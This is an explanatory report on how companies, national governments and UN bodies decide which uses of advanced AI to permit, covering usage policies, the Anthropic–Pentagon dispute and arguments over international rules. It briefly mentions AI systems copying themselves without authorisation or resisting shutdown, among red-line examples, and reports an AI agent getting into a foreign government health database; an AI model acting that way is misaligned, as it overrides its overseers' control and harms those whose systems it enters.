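# How governments and the United Nations could decide which uses of advanced AI to permit

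## What is to be decided, and which bodies could decide it

Advanced AI models have many uses. The same large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can summarise a patient's history for a doctor, find forbidden opinions among millions of messages for a censor, and help a weapons designer with the chemistry of a nerve agent. A government that banned the technology would lose the medical use along with the harmful ones, and a government that permitted it without limits would allow all three. Much of the international discussion is therefore about which uses of AI to leave alone, limit or forbid.

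Companies and a few governments make most of these choices today, and many other governments want to take part. In the UN General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, 128 delegations spoke about AI, compared with five in 2022, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026). How much these governments can achieve depends on the kind of rule they seek and the powers of the bodies where they might seek it.

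### Rules on uses and rules on capabilities

A *use restriction* limits what people may do with an AI system. One example is a ban on social scoring, the practice of rating people's general conduct and using the scores to grant or withhold benefits. Under such a ban, a hospital could still use the same software to rank patients by urgency. A *capability restriction* limits what an AI system may be able to do, whoever uses it. One example is a rule against releasing any model that can guide a beginner through making a nerve agent, even if all the developer's customers are honest.

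The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) sorts its examples in much the same way. Two non-profit organisations, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, run this appeal, and more than 300 prominent people have signed it. The organisers define *red lines* as uses or behaviours of AI to forbid in all circumstances. Their examples of uses include mass surveillance and handing nuclear launch decisions to AI. They illustrate behaviours with systems that can copy themselves without explicit human authorisation, and systems that people cannot switch off immediately after losing control of them. They also list the "uncontrolled release" of hacking agents as a behaviour, although releasing a system is something a person does.

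A use restriction spares the good uses, but somebody has to catch the person who breaks it, often after the harm. If that person is a state censor, the police who would enforce the rule work for the same government. A capability restriction takes effect earlier and applies to a fairly small number of developers. It also limits people with good reasons to use the capability, since a model that cannot discuss nerve agents is less help to a doctor treating a poisoning. It would not work against the censor, because sorting text by its content is so basic to a language model that one unable to do it could not read the patient's history either. Either kind of rule could hinder the weapons designer, but only a use restriction could hinder the censor.

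### Three possible answers

Governments can allow a use of advanced AI, allow it on conditions, or forbid it. For example, states could simply allow doctors to use AI to summarise patients' records. Doctors would still have to obey national law on medicine and privacy, but no special international rule would apply. Allowing a use requires no decision, because international law broadly leaves states free to do what no rule forbids. If negotiations over a use fail, it is therefore in effect allowed, and each government and company sets its own limits.

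The Global Call would forbid AI systems that pass for human beings without disclosing that they are AI, which amounts to allowing those that do disclose it. This is a *conditional prohibition*, a ban that lifts once somebody meets the stated conditions. The same appeal also proposes an outright ban, which no condition would lift, on generating child sexual abuse material.

An absolute ban and a conditional one may differ only in phrasing. The appeal's red line on weapons covers those that kill "without meaningful human control". One can read this as an absolute ban on a narrow class of weapons, or as permission for every weapon that kills under such control, provided a human is clearly accountable. On the second reading, the dispute is over what that control must consist of.

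### Two meanings of consensus

Diplomats use "consensus" for a way of adopting a text. In ordinary speech it means *broad agreement*, meaning that most states or people hold the same view. Either can easily occur without the other.

The United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN*, a guide for organisers of student simulations, gives the basic diplomatic definition of consensus, which is that all member states agree to adopt a draft without taking a vote. If 192 states accept the text and one asks for a vote, there is no consensus. States that join a consensus may still have reservations about parts of the text and explain them, as long as they don't object strongly enough to force a vote. According to the guide, roughly 80% of General Assembly resolutions are adopted this way.

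The two meanings can differ widely, as votes in the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and financial matters, showed on 25 November 2026. The committee approved thirteen texts that day, twelve of them by recorded vote, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). A text on sand and dust storms had broad agreement without consensus, with 179 states in favour, three against and one abstaining; the United States objected to its mention of meetings held in Tehran. A Russian draft on AI governance had neither broad agreement nor consensus. It passed by 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, and the United Kingdom remarked that the vote showed a lack of consensus.

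Even so, the AI vote is weak evidence of which uses of AI states would permit. The draft concerned the UN's role in discussing non-military AI for development, so a government could vote against it and still favour a worldwide ban on social scoring. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. The European Union complained that the draft was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions there had taken place.

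The Assembly seeks consensus by custom, and if a state objects, the text goes to a vote, which that state may well lose. Under a *consensus rule*, a text passes only if no state formally objects, so every participant holds a veto. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), under which states discuss autonomous weapons, works this way. The main argument for seeking consensus, given in the UN guide, is that states outvoted on a recommendation are less likely to carry it out. The drawback of a consensus rule is that one determined government can hold up all the others, or get the text weakened to a version it will accept.

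### Who takes part, and what the result is worth in law

A decision is *intergovernmental* if only states make it. A *multi-stakeholder* process also involves companies, researchers and civil society, with or without a vote. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, first held in Geneva in July 2026, is multi-stakeholder. The UN describes it as a platform for "all governments and stakeholders", and it took written submissions from companies and academics as well as member states. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired the Dialogue, which is a forum for discussion.

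Letting outsiders take part has a practical benefit, because developers know most about what their systems can do, and the people affected by the systems know things that neither developers nor diplomats do. But companies have an interest in weak rules for themselves, and the largest can afford to attend every meeting. One common compromise is to consult widely and leave the decision to states. The Global Call suggested this approach for its red lines. Scientists, civil society and industry would help define them through the Global Dialogue, and then either the General Assembly or a group of willing governments would open negotiations on a treaty.

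A negotiation can produce a *binding instrument*, which is a treaty or protocol that legally obliges the states that join it, or *soft law*, which consists of declarations, resolutions and guidelines that states endorse without taking on legal duties. In 2021, all 193 member states of UNESCO (the UN's agency for education, science and culture) adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which calls for a prohibition on social scoring and mass surveillance but does not oblige states to enact one. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the first binding international treaty on the subject. A little over fifty countries have endorsed it, counting the members of the European Union.

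Governments often give up binding force in this way to gain wider support, since more of them will endorse a text that imposes few obligations. A nonbinding text can later lead to a treaty. The General Assembly's Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 created no treaty duties, but in 1966 the Assembly adopted two covenants that turned much of it into binding law for the states that ratified them. Eighteen years is a long time in the development of AI, however, and a treaty does not bind states that stay out of it.

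### The General Assembly

The General Assembly is the only main body of the UN in which all 193 members sit, each with one vote. The United Nations Charter of 1945 allows it to discuss nearly anything and make recommendations to states, but it cannot order a state to permit or forbid a use of AI.

An ordinary resolution needs a simple majority of the members present and voting, and abstentions do not count. A two-thirds majority is needed for "important questions", which include recommendations on international peace and security, elections to the Security Council, and the budget. The Russian draft on AI, for example, had the support of 58% of the states that voted for or against it, which is enough for an ordinary resolution. Under the two-thirds rule it would have needed 91 votes, twelve more than it received. Committees only recommend drafts, and the full Assembly decides whether to adopt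 them.

Within the UN, the Assembly approves the budget, divides the cost among the members, and may set up whatever subsidiary bodies it needs. It used this last power to create the Global Dialogue and the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Funding such bodies is harder than creating them, because budgetary questions require a two-thirds majority. Zambia abstained on the AI draft in November because poorer countries had no secure funding to take part in the second Global Dialogue.

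The Assembly can also start a treaty by calling a negotiating conference, or by adopting the finished text of a convention and opening it for signature. Each state acquires duties under the treaty only when it joins, regardless of how it voted on the text.

### The Security Council

Five of the Security Council's fifteen members are permanent (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. All UN members agree in the Charter to carry out the Council's decisions. No other UN body has a general power to bind states to particular rules they have not accepted.

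A Security Council decision on anything other than procedure needs nine votes, and any permanent member can defeat it by voting against it. An abstention does not block it, so a permanent member that dislikes a draft can let it pass without supporting it. All five permanent members have used the veto, according to the United Nations' *voting system* page. Between April and October 2026, Russia vetoed three drafts, two of them together with China.

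The Security Council must find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression before it can use its enforcement powers. It may then require measures such as the interruption of trade or communications, and if those are inadequate it may authorise military action. It normally deals with particular crises, but it has occasionally made general law. Resolution 1540 of 2004, for example, requires every state to have laws against private groups acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A rule against using AI to help such groups acquire these weapons would be a modest extension of that resolution. Social scoring inside one country would be much harder to present as a threat to international peace. The United States and China, home to the leading AI developers, both hold vetoes, so either could block a rule it opposed.

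When a veto blocks the Council, the Assembly can take up the matter under its "Uniting for peace" resolution of 1950. It can then recommend collective measures, according to the United Nations' *Functions and powers of the General Assembly*, but it cannot order them.

### The Human Rights Council, UN agencies and treaty conferences

The Human Rights Council is a smaller body of 47 states elected by the Assembly. It decides by simple majority, no state has a veto, and its resolutions are not binding. It can appoint independent experts, open inquiries and question governments in public about their record. Surveillance and censorship fall squarely within its remit, but the nerve agent fits much less well. The United States is an important absentee, having ended its participation by executive order in February 2025, as the Ukrainian news agency UNN's *The United States explained its withdrawal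 from the UN Human Rights Council* (2026) recounts.

UN agencies have their own members and constitutions. At UNESCO, the General Conference of member states can adopt a recommendation by simple majority and a convention by two thirds. In both cases each member must put the text before its competent national authorities within a year, but a government that considers the text and does nothing has complied. By contrast, the World Health Organization can adopt regulations on certain health matters, and these regulations bind every member that does not opt out in time.

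States that have joined a treaty usually hold regular conferences to run it, and the treaty or the conference's own rules set out how they make decisions. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the parties try for consensus on matters of substance, wait 24 hours if they fail, and then decide by a two-thirds majority. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) has no such vote when consensus fails. Some treaties go further than either. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals, for example, lets a large majority tighten certain limits for all the parties, including those that voted against. These conferences can do more than the General Assembly, but they cover fewer states and only their treaty's subject. For most uses of AI, states would have to negotiate a treaty first.

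### From a concern to a working rule

Turning a worry about some use of AI into an international rule that works takes about nine steps. Governments seldom take them strictly in order, because negotiators reopen the wording, new facts undermine an earlier agreement, and the choice of forum affects whose views are heard.

1. Find out who decides about the use now, and what companies and national laws already allow.
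2. Decide whether it needs an international rule at all, or whether national rules would do.
3. Write down what the rule forbids, what it allows, and on what conditions.
4. Agree on the facts, such as what current systems can do and what harm has followed.
5. Consult the public and the groups with an interest in the outcome.
6. Choose a forum, with its membership, its voting rule and its legal powers.
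7. Negotiate the text, drawing on what helped or hindered earlier agreements on weapons and on civilian technologies.
8. Make the agreement binding on the states willing to join, and put it into their national law.
9. Check that the parties keep the rule, and revise it as the technology changes.

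## What companies and national governments decide today

An AI model's developer is the first to decide how it may be used. The developer writes a usage policy that customers must accept to use the model, and can cut off anyone who breaks it. Governments can add to the developer's limits or override them, because they pass laws, buy AI for their own agencies, and can delay a model's release or export.

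### What the companies forbid

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, brought a new policy into force on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms. OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, did so on 20 November. The table gives the main limits in Anthropic's *Usage Policy* and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
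| Weapons | No designing, producing or testing of weapons; no software for targeting or fire control | No development, procurement or use of weapons, including conventional ones |
| Surveillance | No tracking of people without their consent; no predictive policing | No real-time biometric identification in public spaces; no facial recognition databases without consent |
| Social scoring | None without notice or consent | None |
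| Elections | No false or deceptive election material; no automated calls that hide their artificial origin | No political campaigning or lobbying; no election interference |
| Government customers | Anthropic may agree different limits by contract if it judges the safeguards adequate | National security, intelligence and police uses need OpenAI's approval |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies differ most on elections. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* explains that the company's ban on campaigning covers "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, even if every word is true. Anthropic's rules are mainly about deception, so a candidate who wanted AI to write thousands of honest leaflets could probably use Claude but not ChatGPT. OpenAI bans social scoring outright, while Anthropic bans it only under certain conditions. Anthropic expressly forbids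 analysing content to censor it for a government. OpenAI has no clause that specific, but it bans interfering with people's exercise of their human rights.

Each company writes its own policy and can change it without anyone else's agreement, though some consult the public first. OpenAI's changelog lists fourteen revisions since February 2021, and the company announced the latest a month before it took effect. In February 2025, Google dropped a long-standing promise not to pursue weapons or surveillance beyond international norms, as CNN reported in *Google erases promise not to use AI technology for weapons or surveillance*. Companies can also make exceptions to their policies. Google allows them wherever "harms are outweighed by substantial benefits to the public", according to 9to5Google, and OpenAI grants them to particular partners case by case.

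To enforce these rules, the companies monitor what customers do. Anthropic's Safeguards Team can warn users, slow their access, or suspend or end it. OpenAI has similar powers and lets users appeal. Google uses both automated systems and human reviewers, according to its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*. A company can monitor requests only if they pass through systems it can see. A developer that publishes a model's files for anyone to run can't see the requests people make on their own computers. A company whose model runs on a classified military network may also see very little, so the most secret government uses are the hardest for companies to check. OpenAI accepts, in the national security principles it published in July 2026, that its visibility in highly sensitive settings "may appropriately be limited".

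### The Seoul commitments of 2024

Governments have tried to get companies to commit to limits on their own AI development. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and the United Kingdom, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds beyond which the company would consider a model's risks intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

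The signatories chose their own thresholds, and the Seoul commitments included no inspectors or penalties. Many companies published a framework by the Paris deadline, but some did not. These frameworks are the main result of Seoul, and they mostly cover what models can do. Anthropic now has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons production, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and the automation of AI research. A government that used a safe model to watch its citizens would not cross any of these thresholds. Part of the Seoul commitments has become law in the European Union, where the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks.

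### Governments as lawmakers

A legislature has a better claim than a company to decide which uses of advanced AI to permit, because voters elect it, it debates in public, and its laws can bind the government as well as private firms. The EU's AI Act bans a short list of practices, but it exempts military and national security uses.

The US Congress has not settled the military questions either. *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (Axios, April 2026) reported that, without new laws, companies' limits on military use could remain open to loopholes and workarounds. Much of the remaining policy comes from the executive branch, and presidents can change it. In October 2024, the Biden administration issued guidance that barred national security agencies from, among other things, taking humans out of decisions on launching nuclear weapons. President Trump rescinded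 that guidance in June 2026, in one sentence of a memorandum in which he also ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days.

Because of gaps in the law, a promise to use AI only lawfully may also permit a good deal that many people would call mass surveillance. US agencies can buy people's location and browsing records from data brokers without a warrant, and AI makes it easy to combine millions of these records. In a March 2026 court brief, two civil liberties groups warned about the breadth of data that the Pentagon and other agencies collect and what AI tools could do with it (ACLU and CDT, 2026).

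### The government as customer: Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Claude in military operations in 2024, according to a court order reproduced by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work, but its contracts still barred "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), citing the later court opinion, reports that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told his department in January 2026 to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept the language. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

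The next day Hegseth publicly directed his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might expose the military to spying or sabotage. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, and Trump banned it across the federal government. The department made the designation formal on 3 March, and three days later its chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

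The two sides disagreed mainly about who could rule out the two uses. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, Todd Blanche of the Justice Department wrote that military authority belonged to the president and the Pentagon, not to a technology company. Hegseth also argued that a model with too many restrictions might stop working during an operation. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from a think tank that supports the administration, argued that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but that a supplier of critical systems should not keep control over lawful military uses.

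Anthropic replied that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. Its lawyer told the judges in May that the government could choose not to buy the model if it did not meet the government's needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The company also said the Pentagon was contradicting itself by calling Claude a danger while requiring Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months.

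The fear of a failed operation is a good reason to choose another supplier, but a poor reason to stop a contractor from using Claude in work unrelated to the military. Anthropic's argument about weapons is also stronger than its argument about surveillance. A developer knows a lot about how often its model makes mistakes, which matters directly for weapons, but it has no special standing to decide how much surveillance a democracy should allow.

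### What the courts decided

Hegseth had acted under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended one designation on 26 March, finding evidence of "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation" (NTD, *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*). In her view, the Pentagon had not shown that Anthropic's insistence on limits might lead to sabotage. On 27 August she struck down the designation, the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the ruling leaves the Pentagon free to reject Claude but not to punish Anthropic for refusing its terms.

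In April, the federal appeals court in Washington took the opposite view of the other designation and declined to suspend it. In its order, quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the military's AI supply during a war. On 25 September, a panel upheld the designation by two votes to one, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority found it reasonable for the Pentagon to act after Anthropic's refusal and rejected the claim of retaliation.

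On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Seventeen former officials backed the request, warning of a threat to all defence contractors (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider*, 2026). The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because in three major cases since 2018 the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive.

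The Washington designation still stands. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the Pentagon expected to have all its classified work off Claude by October. The two courts ruled on what a government may do to a supplier that refuses to help with mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and neither was asked whether those uses should be allowed.

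### What the other companies agreed to

The Pentagon had other suppliers, including OpenAI. Their agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026). As written, these limits go at least as far as the two that Anthropic would not give up, but much depends on how the terms are defined. Under OpenAI's July principles, "appropriate human judgment" over the use of force requires people to decide in advance what type of target a weapon may attack, where, and for how long, but not to approve each of its actions. Some systems that other people would call autonomous weapons could meet these conditions and so be permitted.

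Google conceded more in its April 2026 agreement with the Pentagon, which allows "any lawful government purpose" and gives the company no right to veto the government's operational decisions, according to Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*. Axios reported that Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, whereas OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over its own. Nearly 600 Google employees signed a letter against the deal. Fortune (2026) recounted that a similar revolt in 2018 had made Google give up Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, but this time management did not give in.

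One company's refusal may thus do little more than change the supplier. To prevent a use, every company with a good enough model would have to refuse, and each would give up business that a competitor could take. The customer can also build its own system or use a model whose files are public.

Hegseth serves an elected president and can claim a mandate that Amodei lacks. OpenAI's principles acknowledge that the company "is not elected and is not a government oversight body". The mandate is less convincing when the government wants to watch the people who elect it. Voters can't punish surveillance they don't know about, and those in power gain from watching their opponents. Democracies normally rely on legislatures and courts to restrain the executive in such cases. OpenAI supports legislation on military AI for that reason. Until it passes, companies are using contracts to set some of the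 limits that a legislature would normally set.

### The presidential memorandum of June 2026

On 5 June 2026, while both lawsuits were running, Trump signed a White House memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), that makes such contracts harder to keep. It directs the heads of national security agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that "have repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the president's policies. One of those policies is that no company should be able, without the government's knowledge and approval, to block, disable or materially change an AI system that the military depends on. Agency heads may grant exceptions for up to a year, and must report each one to the White House within 30 days.

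The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) read the memorandum as an order to drop AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, though its wording is less direct. A company could argue that a clause against surveillance is a promise by the customer and gives the supplier no way to switch anything off. But the agencies decide what counts as a pattern of conduct, and a company that had watched the Anthropic dispute would probably be reluctant to rely on that argument.

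The memorandum also sets limits. Agencies may not use AI to censor free speech or to conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", and commanders remain accountable for how they use it. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the policy as a way to get reliable AI from several suppliers while ensuring responsible use. The privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dismisses the memorandum's assurances on civil liberties as lip service. The surveillance ban adds little to the law, since it covers only what is already unlawful or unauthorised. Under its final section, the memorandum creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a citizen who suspected a breach would have to rely on other laws or on the agencies to police themselves.

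The policy has merit because a military that relies on a system in battle can't let a supplier turn it off over a disagreement, and most voters would presumably want soldiers to answer to elected leaders before company executives. But the government could secure a dependable supply while accepting written limits on use, as the Pentagon did with OpenAI.

### Governments as gatekeepers

A government can also decide whether anyone can use a model at all. An executive order of 2 June 2026 authorises the National Security Agency (NSA) to decide which systems are "covered frontier models" and to set up a review before their public release, so that developers can fix any flaws it finds, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. Developers take part voluntarily. The order asks them to submit models up to 30 days before they plan to release them to other trusted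 partners, MeriTalk reported.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models by invoking export controls, the laws under which companies need permission to send sensitive technology abroad. The models became available again on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of a new model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, argues that the United States now has a licensing system in practice, although the executive order disclaims any licensing requirement.

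Holding back a model, like a capability restriction, stops doctors as well as weapons designers from using it. A delay of a few weeks can make sense while developers fix a flaw that would help criminals break into computers. But holding back a model does not prevent social scoring or censorship, because older models are good enough for both. The NSA knows a great deal about computer security, but it is an awkward choice of reviewer because it is also one of the world's largest surveillance agencies and a likely user of the models it reviews.

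People outside the United States had no vote in any of these decisions. Anthropic fought to keep a limit on mass surveillance of Americans, and OpenAI defines mass domestic surveillance as a government's surveillance of people within its own jurisdiction. Neither would stop the United States from using these companies' models to watch the population of another country.

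## Deciding which uses need an international rule

When one country's government or companies choose how to use AI, people in other countries may bear the consequences without a say in the choice. An international rule could protect them. But such a rule can take years to negotiate, and it applies the same decision to every country, including those that would have chosen differently. As *What should be internationalised in AI governance?* points out, international cooperation is complex and costly, and some AI problems do not require it.

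### The case for international rules

Harm from AI can cross a border without anyone intending it. On 23 September 2026, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an AI agent (a system that carries out computer tasks by itself) built by OpenAI had got into a government health database, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Australia could not have prevented this by regulating how Australians use AI. On the same day, Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's Scientific Panel, told the Security Council that individual countries cannot contain the risks of the most advanced AI. The risks he named were catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control over AI systems, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

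However, much of the harm from AI stays in the country where it is used, even if the system comes from abroad. If an American model misreads scans in a Kenyan hospital, Kenya can stop its hospitals from using it. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argues that regulation should reach as far as the harm does, because otherwise it can't control the harm effectively. By that principle, misread scans need only a national rule, while an agent that breaks into foreign computers needs a wider one. The United States could have made OpenAI contain the agent without an international rule, but American legislators answer to Americans and have less reason to protect Australians.

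Rivalry is another argument for common rules. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues that governments and companies may neglect safety when being ahead brings large benefits, and compares this danger to the nuclear race of the last century. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council in November that commercial interests and geopolitical rivalry were driving an uncontrolled race, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the European Union warned at the Global Dialogue in July of a race to the bottom.

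A simple game with invented numbers shows how a rule could help. Two rival states each decide whether to use AI in some dangerous way. If both hold back, each gets a benefit of 3, and if both go ahead, each gets 2. If only one goes ahead, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each state does better by going ahead whatever the other does (4 instead of 3, or 2 instead of 1), so both end up with 2 when they could have had 3. Both would gain from a rule, provided each could detect and punish cheating by the other.

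Suppose instead that going ahead alone brings a payoff of only 2, because the use gives little advantage over a rival. Each state then prefers to hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same, and a public promise may be enough. Many uses don't need even a promise. For example, a country that requires careful testing of diagnostic software gives no advantage to a rival that skips the tests, and its own patients get safer care, though perhaps a little later.

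The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that firms may relocate to avoid strict rules. Moving does not always help them, because a country or bloc can apply its law to everything sold there, as the EU does with its AI Act. A company that left Paris for Dubai would still have to comply to serve French customers.

A company might not even need to move to avoid a rule. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes a dispute about how far European rules spread abroad. On one view, a company can sell the same model everywhere and give only its European customers the risk assessments and other documents that EU law requires. On the other view, the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and companies that sign the code will follow it worldwide because a separate version for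 each market would cost too much.

Fear of losing business can lead governments to weaken a law even if no firm relocates. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, reports that France and Germany cited competitiveness when they successfully lobbied for looser requirements on general-purpose models in the AI Act. Relocation is a bigger worry for activities that need no customers, such as a criminal group's hacking or a secret weapons laboratory.

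Another argument is that fairness requires giving people a say in decisions that affect them. The United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%, according to the UN panel's figures cited by Tanner and colleagues. Guterres complained in November that most states have had little say in the AI technologies that will shape their futures. In an online forum, Oladimeji similarly complains that countries like Nigeria have little say in the think tanks and policy networks that discuss AI governance. Schwab and colleagues note that no African state took part in negotiating the Council of Europe's AI treaty.

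A government may want a say without wanting to forbid anything. In the consultations before the Global Dialogue, governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with things like skills and infrastructure) first, while most other groups put safety first. Wilkinson and colleagues think many developing countries care more about getting computing power and data than about writing their own AI rules. Kenya and Nigeria are exceptions. They are drafting some of the most demanding duties on AI providers among the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied. Giving every government a seat would not give every person a voice, because a government that censors its citizens would also speak for them at the UN.

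Several governments nonetheless want to do more together. France's foreign minister, who chaired the Security Council's September meeting, urged states to write common rules within the UN and set up a global mechanism to govern AI, according to the Chinese-language report *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026). Britain's foreign secretary argued that countries will get AI's great benefits only once regulation is in place. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for equal attention to development and security. In November he told the Council that AI could become a powerful tool for peace or make conflicts worse, according to People's Daily's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). These appeals are general enough to be compatible with very different rules.

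### The case against

Countries disagree about privacy, free speech and police powers, so a common rule on surveillance would either impose some countries' values on others or be too vague to restrain anyone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that coordination limits national sovereignty, leaves states less room to fit rules to their own cultures and institutions, and reduces experimentation. If twenty countries regulate AI tutors differently, others can copy whatever works best, but a single world rule would prevent this. Russia's delegate told the Security Council in September that each state should decide on its own controls, and that the international dialogue should include only governments and proceed by consensus.

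However, values differ much less on some uses than on others. No government openly defends helping terrorists start an epidemic. Outsiders have little reason to believe a government that says its people accept mass surveillance if those people cannot safely object.

The UN may also be the wrong body to write the rules. Wilkinson and colleagues want more international coordination, but they think the UN lacks the speed and technical capacity to keep up with AI, and they share the worry that seeking consensus weakens its texts. Authoritarian governments can also use the UN. In November, a committee approved the Russian draft on AI governance, which showed that a government with a long record of censorship can win a vote on AI rules, although the draft did not endorse censorship.

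National and regional lawmakers are open to capture too. The digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels reportedly rose by more than half in the four years to 2025, when it reached $175 million. Governments could limit the danger at the UN by keeping each agreement narrow. A government would have far fewer ways to misuse a ban on AI help with biological weapons than to misuse a general UN authority over AI.

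Rules written early may preserve mistaken assumptions. The policy analyst Anton Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, calls the EU's AI Act "a snapshot of 2023's best and worst assumptions about AI". The EU has already postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months, and a treaty among 193 states would be much harder to correct than a law among 27. Bans can also prevent useful work. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told the Security Council about a discovery by his company that might lead to new gene therapies, and a broad ban on AI in biology could block similar research. President Trump objected to restraining AI more generally at the General Assembly in September, saying "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

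Waiting is also risky. The UN's Scientific Panel observed in its July report that policymakers need evidence to govern AI, but that it may be too late to act once the evidence is clear. Waiting is riskier when the harm can't be undone, as with the release of a pathogen made with AI's help, than when a health ministry can withdraw a bad diagnostic tool.

The most practical objection is that the leading powers will refuse to be bound. According to Global Times, Trump told the Assembly that the United States would have nothing to do with any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* reports that his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had already rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" in 2025. In September 2026, Kratsios warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".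 Leicht doubts that any American government would let other countries dictate its AI policy, and thinks the UN has no real power to act against a major power's wishes. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training.

These are strong reasons to doubt that a world regulator for AI will exist soon, but weaker reasons to doubt that the powers will ever agree on even one use. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Center on International Cooperation reports that a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents was one of the developments around the General Assembly's debate in September 2026. Neither country had to accept a regulator for either agreement.

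### Leicht's alternative: govern deployment

Leicht's advice is for "middle powers", meaning the advanced economies other than the United States and China. He thinks campaigners for AI safety have wasted these countries' limited influence by trying to use their laws, and treaties among them, to change how American and Chinese companies develop AI. He argues that if EU rules ever became a real burden, American developers could ask their government to pressure the EU. He also thinks such campaigns backfire, because they let opponents in Washington dismiss AI safety as a European import.

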